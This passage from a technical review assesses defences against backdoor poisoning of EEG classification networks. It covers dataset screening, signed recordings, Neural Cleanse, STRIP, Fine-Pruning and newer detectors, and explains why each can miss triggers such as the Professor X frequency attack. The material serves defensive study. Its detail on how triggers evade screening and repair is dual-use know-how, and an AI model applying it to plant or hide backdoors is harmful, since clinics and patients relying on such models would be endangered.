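2. subtracts the class average $\mu$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the features vary most;
3. gives each trial the score $\big(v^\top(h_i-\mu)\big)^2$;
4. discards the highest-scoring trials and trains a new network on the rest.

If the target class contains both clean and poisoned trials, the difference between the two groups adds variance, and $v$ may point from one group to the other. The smaller group lies farther from the average, so the poisoned trials should get the highest scores.

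Activation clustering starts from the same features. The developer reduces them to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. A clean class should not separate naturally into two groups. If the class is poisoned, one cluster should be small and compact and contain mostly triggered trials.

Liu and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures on EEGNet by scoring 5,000 clean trials and 500 trials poisoned with Professor X, then plotting the scores as histograms. The two groups didn't separate clearly on any of the three datasets. This suggests that the method would struggle, but the histograms don't show how many poisoned trials it would catch. The usual version discards one and a half times the expected number of poisoned trials, here 750 of 5,500. Discarding 750 trials at random would remove about 68 of the 500 poisoned ones, so judging the method requires knowing how many more than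 68 it removes.

The test also doesn't compare Professor X with a simpler trigger, such as the pulse. If Spectral Signatures detected the pulse but missed Professor X, Professor X's design would explain the miss. If it missed both, the method may be unsuitable for EEG.

I found no test of activation clustering on an EEG backdoor, but a result from a related field is discouraging. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, which process streams of discrete events, by changing when events occur. It tested three kinds of timing trigger on six combinations of dataset and network. With the threshold set so that 1% of clean samples would raise a false alarm, activation clustering detected none of the samples with one trigger and usually did no better than chance with another. It exceeded chance in only three of the 18 cases, and two of those results varied so much between training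 runs that *Temporal Poisoning* doesn't count them as detections.

*TrojanTime* (2025), a study of backdoors in time-series classification, had more success with a simpler measure. In successfully backdoored models, poisoned samples produced much stronger responses than clean ones, especially in the later layers. The study sorted samples by response strength and isolated the top 5% as suspects. This helped remove the backdoor when 10% of the data were poisoned, even though it could catch at most half of the poisoned samples. On EEG, a loose electrode or a person with an unusually strong signal might also produce strong responses.

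### Why differences between people get in the way

Both clustering and Spectral Signatures assume that poison is the main reason for a class to split into groups. EEG classes already contain groups, because every person's signals differ. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trials in the target class is poisoned, and the trigger shifts their features by a distance $\Delta$, the shift adds a variance of

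$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

along its own direction. For Spectral Signatures to work, this has to exceed the largest variance that clean trials have in any other direction.

In the 2020 error-detection and motor-imagery experiments, about a sixth of the trials with the target label were poisoned. If clean features have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, the trigger has to shift the features by about $2.7\sigma$ for $v$ to reflect it. If differences between people add a further spread of $2\sigma$ in some direction, the required shift rises to about $6\sigma$. With a smaller shift, $v$ would mostly reflect those differences, and honest contributors with unusual EEG would get the highest scores.

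Subtracting each person's own average from their features removes this problem but can hide poisoned trials. If a fraction $q$ of one person's trials in the class is poisoned, the shift still adds $q(1-q)\Delta^2$ to the variance of that person's features. When all of the trials are poisoned, $q=1$ and the added variance is zero, because the trigger has become part of the person's average. All the poisoned trials in Meng and colleagues' experiments came from one person who supplied no clean ones, so the subtraction would have hidden them. A developer would have to look for unusual people as well as unusual trials within each person's data.

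The same difficulty affects a simple label check, in which the developer trains a model on everyone else's data and counts how often it agrees with one contributor's labels. In the 2020 motor-imagery data, a clean EEGNet was right about 63% of the time for a new person. Half of the poison supplier's labels were false, so agreement would have been around 50%, or 13 points lower. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, about one honest person in ten would score as low.

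Counting the labels would have been more effective, because a contributor whose 160 trials are all labelled "both feet" stands out. An attacker could avoid detection by including clean trials from other classes. Counting would also miss Professor X, which poisons every class and keeps the true labels.

### Defences that act during training

*TimeGuard* (2026) distinguishes defences that remove suspicious samples before training from those that let a developer train a clean model on poisoned data. It describes both as largely unexplored for time series. Its method is designed for forecasting future values, so it doesn't transfer directly to classifying EEG trials.

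E2ABL, published in 2024, extends anti-backdoor learning to time-series classification. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), anti-backdoor learning aims to produce a clean model directly from poisoned data. It relies on the observation that networks often learn poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. The developer stops training early, isolates the examples that the network already fits best, and then trains the network to forget the link between those examples and their label. *TimeGuard* notes that the E2ABL work mainly evaluates existing methods and does not design one around the order of values in time.

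This approach might suit EEG better than images. If a two-class model can reach only 65% confidence on each clean trial, its average loss is about 0.65, barely below the 0.69 of guessing. A poisoned trial that it classifies with 95% confidence has a loss of 0.05. In an easy image task, clean examples also reach low losses quickly, so the gap is narrower. However, some people produce much clearer EEG than others, so a developer who isolates the trials with the lowest loss could discard the most useful data. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing E2ABL or a similar method on recordings from many people.

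The survey also lists Mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends pairs of training examples and their labels, as a way to dilute triggers. Jiang and colleagues tried other augmentation methods against the EEG pulse, but their results don't show whether Mixup would work because, unlike those methods, it can replace the original poisoned trials with blends.

Federated learning makes screening harder because the developer never sees the recordings. *SAFE* by Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) treats each person as a separate participant and uses deliberately disturbed trials in local training to make the model more robust. Across five EEG datasets, it outperformed 14 other methods in accuracy and resistance to attack. However, the attacks were evasion attacks, and a model that withstands small disturbances could still learn a planted trigger.

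### Provenance and checks on each contributor

Screening would matter less if developers could verify who made a recording and whether anyone had changed it. Bagley and colleagues recommend giving each device a unique digital credential during manufacture. When the device connects to another system, it would prove its identity by answering a challenge that requires the matching secret key. They also recommend that devices accept only firmware signed by a verified party.

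The same credential could sign recordings, although nobody seems to have tested this as a backdoor defence on an EEG dataset. The device would compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and sign it with its secret key. Changing a single voltage afterwards would invalidate the signature, so a developer could detect that someone had altered the stored file with a pulse, a spatial filter or a Professor X trigger.

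Ordinary filtering would invalidate the signature too. Dataset publishers would therefore have to distribute the raw recordings with the code that processes them, and the labels would need their own signature. Recordings already in public archives have no signature, and adding one now would protect only against later changes. A signature also can't detect interference that reached the electrodes during the recording, because the device would sign the contaminated signal as genuine.

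For unsigned data, a developer can check each contributor's trials separately for the harmonics of a pulse or for the unusually similar amplitudes that the Professor X attack creates. Researchers have not yet measured how often either check would flag honest data.

Training with one contributor left out offers a more general check, also untested. For contributor $k$, the developer compares two models on that contributor's own trials:

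$$G_k=A_k^{\text{with}}-A_k^{\text{without}}.$$

$A_k^{\text{with}}$ is the share of the trials for which the model predicts the given label when contributor $k$'s data are in the training set, and $A_k^{\text{without}}$ is the same share when those data are left out. A model that has learned a trigger can fit the poisoned trials almost perfectly, but a model trained without them has to rely on the brain signal to classify them.

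In the 2020 motor-imagery experiment, the poisoned DeepCNN classified 88% of the scored test trials as the target class at the middle pulse strength. If it fitted the poisoned training trials about as well, $G_k$ would be nearly 40 points for the person who supplied the poison. Honest contributors would also have positive gaps, because networks memorise some of their training data, so the developer would look for a gap much larger than the others. Such a gap could also reveal clean-label poison, because learning the trigger raises $A_k^{\text{with}}$ even when every label is true.

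The extra training takes little computation for a small network such as EEGNet, and researchers who test models on one unseen person at a time already train most of the models they need. A foundation model requires much more computation. The developer also has to choose the right unit of data to leave out. An attacker who publishes a dataset can put the trigger into many people's recordings, as in the transfer-learning experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Removing one person would then leave enough poison for the second model to learn the same backdoor, so the developer would have to leave out the whole dataset.

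## Testing and repairing the trained model

A clinic that buys a trained EEG model usually can't screen the training recordings, because the supplier keeps them. It has the model and perhaps a few hundred trials that its own staff recorded and labelled. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) studies the same situation for image classifiers and adds that a buyer may be able to run the model but not see its parameters.

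Image researchers developed Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, three well-known defences that need only a model and some clean data. Liu and colleagues tried them against their own attack, Professor X, which moves chosen EEG frequencies towards the amplitudes of a real trial. None worked well. Liu's team had an interest in seeing the defences fail and reports the results mostly as plots, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence.

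### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class $c$, the defender searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that make the model output $c$ when pasted over any trusted trial $x_i$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards patterns that force the class, and the second penalises large masks. The defender then compares the mask sizes $s_c$ across classes with an anomaly index,

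$$A_c=\frac{|s_c-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-\operatorname{median}(s)|}.$$

A class with an index above 2 and an unusually small mask is suspect.

This logic comes from triggers such as a sticker on a photograph. A sticker covers few pixels, so a small pattern is enough to force the target class, while forcing any other class requires changing much of the image.

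Liu and colleagues report that Professor X easily passed this test on all three of their datasets. The masks and patterns reconstructed from poisoned EEGNets also looked very similar to those from clean ones. They write at one point that the index grows with the size of the reconstructed trigger, which is misleading because the method looks for an unusually small trigger.

#### Why the trigger isn't small

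Professor X's trigger is small when the signal is described by frequency, but not when it is described by time point. On the emotion data, a trial has 62 electrodes and 200 time points, or 12,400 values. The attack alters about ten frequencies on 31 electrodes, which is 5% of the amplitudes in the spectrum. But each altered frequency is a wave that lasts for the whole trial, so the change can reach all 6,200 values on those electrodes. A mask over electrodes and time points would have to cover half the trial to contain the trigger.

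The mask also inserts the same values into every trial, whereas Professor X keeps each trial's phases and so produces a different waveform in each one. A spatial filter causes the same two problems because it remixes every channel at every time point. The narrow period pulse should be easier to reconstruct, since it occupies only about a tenth of the time points.

The comparison is even harder because many trials lie close to the boundary between classes in clean EEG models. A small pattern may therefore be enough to make the model predict a class that has no backdoor.

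#### Too few classes to find an outlier

Neural Cleanse needs several ordinary classes to establish a normal mask size. With two classes, both sizes are equally far from their median, so the anomaly index is always $1/1.4826=0.67$, below the detection threshold of 2.

With three classes, the result depends heavily on the largest mask. If the masks cover 40, 70 and 75 values, the smallest has an index of 4.0 and looks like a backdoor. If the largest covered 105 values instead, the index of the smallest would drop to 0.67, although that class had not changed. About a quarter of clean models would trigger a false alarm if their three mask sizes were drawn uniformly at random from some range.

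Professor X adds a further difficulty because it gives every class its own trigger. Popovic and colleagues describe the same problem in image attacks that send each class to a different target. Small triggers then exist for many classes, so no single class stands out.

### STRIP

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender mixes an incoming trial with $N$ trusted trials, one at a time, and computes the average entropy of the predictions for the mixtures $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

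$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_c(x_n)\log_2 p_c(x_n).$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Overlaying a second photograph obscures the content of the first, but a sticker remains visible and still makes the model predict the target class. With a sticker, the model therefore stays confident whatever the mixture contains, so low entropy is a sign of a trigger.

In Liu and colleagues' test on EEGNet, triggered and clean trials had similar entropy distributions on all three datasets. This may be because two waves of the same frequency can reinforce or cancel each other when added, depending on their phases. If, at some electrode and frequency, a triggered trial has an amplitude of 6 and a trusted trial has an amplitude of 4, their average can have any amplitude from 1 to 5. Mixing trials can thus destroy the precise amplitudes that Professor X relies on.

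A pulse should survive averaging better. Averaging two trials halves the pulse but also reduces unrelated background EEG by a factor of about 1.4, so the pulse becomes only about 29% weaker relative to the background.

Low clean accuracy could help or hinder STRIP. In a two-class task, a prediction of 65% against 35% has an entropy of 0.93 bits, close to the maximum of 1, while 95% against 5% has only 0.29. A trigger that survived mixing should therefore stand out by its low entropy. However, some models assign any unclear input to the same class, which would cause false alarms. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, note that defences of this kind often struggle to tell a trigger from ordinary model uncertainty.

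STRIP also can't clear a model before use, because the clinic has no triggered trials to test at that stage.

### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method by Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, is meant to repair the model without first finding the trigger. The defender runs clean data through the network, measures how strongly each unit responds and removes the least active units first. Pruning stops when clean accuracy starts to fall, and fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. The method relies on large image networks having spare units that stay mostly inactive on clean data and respond mainly to the trigger.

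Removing units from EEGNet barely reduced the success rate of the Professor X attack until about 70% of them were pruned. Liu and colleagues describe only pruning, so this isn't a test of pruning followed by fine-tuning.

EEGNet has little spare capacity for a separate backdoor. The version in these experiments has four filters in its last convolutional layer, so removing one would delete a quarter of the layer. Professor X also uses frequencies that occur in ordinary EEG, so the units that detect its trigger may be active on clean trials too. Pruning would then remove those units last.

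Fine-Pruning is unreliable on images as well. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 2.1%, but BadNets, which pastes a visible patch onto the image, still succeeded 100% of the time. On photographs of road signs, the first attack still had a success rate of 99.99% after Fine-Pruning. The use of EEG data therefore can't fully explain why Fine-Pruning failed against Professor X.

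### Fine-tuning on clean trials

A clinic can also skip the pruning and continue training the model on its trusted trials. Jiang and colleagues found that this weakens an EEG backdoor but often leaves it working.

The small model that Seddik and Seddik analysed may explain why the process is slow. Its trigger detector has little effect on clean trials, so training on them corrects it only weakly. Training on clean data alone would still eventually shrink the detector to zero. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that fine-tuning always succeeds given enough passes through the data, because it becomes equivalent to retraining. With 30 trials from one person, though, a network could memorise them long before the trigger stopped working.

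Stronger forms of fine-tuning change the parameters more. FT-SAM searches for parameters that still work well after small changes, and SAU trains on deliberately perturbed inputs. The table gives Iwahana and colleagues' averages over six image attacks, first clean accuracy and then attack success rate, both in per cent. The last row shows their own method.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
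| None | 93.7 / 99.7 | 94.2 / 99.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.5 / 19.6 | 94.8 / 65.4 |
| FT-SAM | 92.9 / 2.0 | 94.6 / 34.1 |
| SAU | 90.0 / 1.1 | 92.9 / 0.1 |
| Reconstructed latent changes | 92.2 / 2.4 | 93.9 / 2.4 |

The defender in these tests had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. But in three of Jiang and colleagues' four EEG datasets, the new user supplied fewer than 70 trials for fine-tuning. Averages can also be misleading. On road signs, FT-SAM nearly eliminated three of the attacks but left BadNets working 100% of the time.

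### Newer methods from image research

#### Reconstructing the change inside the network

The method in the last row works on the features just before the final layer, so it doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like in the signal. Let $h_i$ be the features of trusted sample $i$ and $w_k$ the final-layer weights for class $k$. The defender finds the smallest single shift $s_k$ that moves every trusted sample into class $k$:

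$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(h_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

A backdoor brings the target class's boundary closer to ordinary samples, so the shift into that class should be unusually short. The defender converts the shift lengths to standard scores, $z_k=(\lVert s_k\rVert-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths, and flags a class with a very low score. To repair the model, the defender adds the flagged shift to clean samples and fine-tunes the model to assign them their correct classes, which strongly corrects the backdoor.

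On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was −1.48 for a clean model and between −2.35 and −2.92 for the poisoned ones, so a threshold of −2 separated them. The same threshold worked for the 43 classes of road signs, but a third image dataset, with 200 classes, needed −3.5.

The threshold of −2 can't be used for most EEG tasks because they have too few classes. With $C$ classes, a standard score can't be lower than $-\sqrt{C-1}$, which is −1 for two classes, −1.41 for three and −1.73 for four. A score below −2 requires at least six classes.

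Artefacts are another problem. With two classes, the length of $s_k$ is the distance from the boundary to the trial that the model places most firmly in the other class, so a single trial with a large artefact could determine the result. A defender with so few classes could skip the outlier test and apply the repair to each class in turn, but this might reduce a clean model's accuracy and would first need to be tested on EEG.

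#### Scanning the final layer

DFBScanner, a tool by Yu and colleagues, inspects only the final-layer weights and needs no data. During training, each poisoned example pushes the target class's weights towards the features that the trigger produces. This can leave traces such as a high average weight, a large bias or an unusually long tail in the weight distribution. The tool combines several such measures into a score for each class and compares it with scores typical of clean models.

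The researchers tested the detector on more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, covering four datasets, 12 network designs and 20 kinds of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. It took about a millisecond per model, which would be fast enough for a website that hosts thousands of models. But if one model in a thousand had a backdoor, only about one in eleven flagged models would have one, so flagged models should go through a slower test before being rejected.

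EEG models have fewer weights to scan. The EEGNet with 2,258 parameters has only 128 weights and two biases in its final layer. With two classes, every training example changes the two classes' weights by equal and opposite amounts, so a shift towards the target class is just as large in the other class's weights, and neither stands out.

#### Searching with limited data

DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, needs only a few clean samples and the ability to run the model. The defender starts from a general template, such as a patch of unknown size and position, and searches for settings that force the model to predict a particular class. The search makes random changes to a candidate trigger, keeps those that work better and occasionally accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck.

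The plain success rate is a poor guide for this search because small improvements may not change any decision. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each sample $x$, let $\delta(x)$ be the probability of the desired class minus the highest probability of any other class, both with the candidate trigger in place. Over $n$ samples, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta(x)}}.$$

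The constant $\lambda$ controls how closely the score follows the true success rate. The standard rule is to report a backdoor when a class's score exceeds 95%, so the method gives a separate result for each class and doesn't need an outlier.

Popovic and colleagues tested the method only on images, including handwritten digits and road signs, and it separated clean from poisoned models almost perfectly. The main exception involved triggers that covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28-pixel digit, enough to redraw it as another digit. The search then found "triggers" in clean models too, most often for the digit 8, because a strong enough pattern can make a model predict a given class without any backdoor.

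On EEG, a 95% threshold would miss some backdoors, including the one in the first error-detection example, which succeeded 76.8% of the time. A lower threshold would catch it, but only a comparison with clean models could show whether the new threshold was too low.

### Other triggers and hidden backdoors

A repair that disables the original trigger may still leave the model vulnerable. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers after defences that included fine-tuning. In some cases the original trigger worked no better than guessing, but different patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers found these patterns by looking for inputs that shift the network's features in the same direction as the original trigger.

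It is debatable how much of this vulnerability comes from the backdoor. Evasion attacks can also make clean models predict a chosen class, and a standard evasion method found alternative patterns about as successfully. Abad and colleagues respond that both searches can lead to the same region of feature space as the original trigger. Running the same search on a clean model would provide a baseline. In either case, a low success rate for one known trigger does not show that a model has been repaired.

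Eggen and colleagues studied backdoors built to resist detection. In their scenario, the attacker controls the training service and alters the finished model's parameters directly. They tested residual networks and vision transformers on everyday photographs and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. Pruning, limiting extreme parameter values and adding noise to the parameters could not remove them without making the models unusable. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can find such a backdoor.

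The reported figures weaken the claim in some cases. In one skin-lesion test, the trigger already made the clean model output the target class 89% of the time, and the backdoor raised this only to 95%. In one tissue test, clean accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, which a buyer might well notice. Other cases are more worrying. For one pair of blood-cell types, the trigger never worked on the clean transformer but worked on the backdoored one 89% of the time, with no loss of accuracy.

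### Testing with a library of artefacts

These results suggest a check that a clinic could run on an EEG model, although nobody has shown how well it works. The clinic would add a library of artefact-like patterns to its trusted trials and compare the suspect model's responses with those of a model that someone else trained independently. Popovic and colleagues' templates are the nearest precedent, but this check uses a clean model's response to the same pattern instead of their fixed threshold.

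The library could include pulses with several periods, sine and sawtooth waves, heartbeat-like spikes, blinks, muscle bursts and mains hum, each at several strengths and on different sets of electrodes. It wouldn't need to contain the attacker's exact trigger, since models trained on one short-period pulse usually respond to others. The clinic should add the patterns before its usual filtering, because real interference would also be present by then, and repeat the test with the patterns added after filtering.

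For a pattern $q$ and a class $c$, let $r_S(q,c)$ be the share of trusted trials from other classes that the suspect model assigns to $c$ when the pattern is present. Let $r_R(q,c)$ be the same share for the reference model, and let $r(0,c)$ stand for either model's share without a pattern. The clinic would calculate

$$D(q,c)=\big[r_S(q,c)-r_S(0,c)\big]-\big[r_R(q,c)-r_R(0,c)\big].$$

This subtracts both the suspect model's ordinary errors and the pattern's effect on a clean model. In the error-detection example, the pulse would raise the target-class rate from about 35% to 85% in the poisoned EEGNet and from 35% to 38% in the clean one, so $D$ would be 47 points. With 100 trials, the random error would be about 5 points. A 20-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance, even after allowing for 400 combinations of pattern and class.

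A suspect model that is more sensitive to a pulse than the reference model could still be clean, since a clean DeepCNN was much more sensitive to the strongest pulse than a clean EEGNet. The reference model should therefore have the same design as the suspect one. Several reference models would be better, because they would show how much clean models normally vary.

Training comparison models is practical for a network as small as EEGNet if suitable public recordings exist for the task and electrode layout. The recordings must come from a different source than the suspect model's training data. If both models learned from the same poisoned dataset, or started from the same poisoned encoder, both could respond to the trigger and the difference between their outputs would disappear.

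A large gap wouldn't prove that anyone had planted a backdoor. For example, the supplier's recordings might have contained a machine's hum mainly during one task, and the model could have learned to associate the two by accident. Either way, the clinic would have reason not to use the model. If a reference model was about as accurate, using it would be safer than trying to repair the suspect one.

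A small gap would rule out only the patterns in the library and others close to them. The check would probably miss Professor X, because the clinic doesn't know which real trial, electrodes and frequencies the attacker used. It would probably also miss a particular spatial filter, a trigger that works only on one class or one person's EEG, and the parameter-based backdoors of Eggen and colleagues, whose triggers come from optimisation and needn't resemble any artefact.
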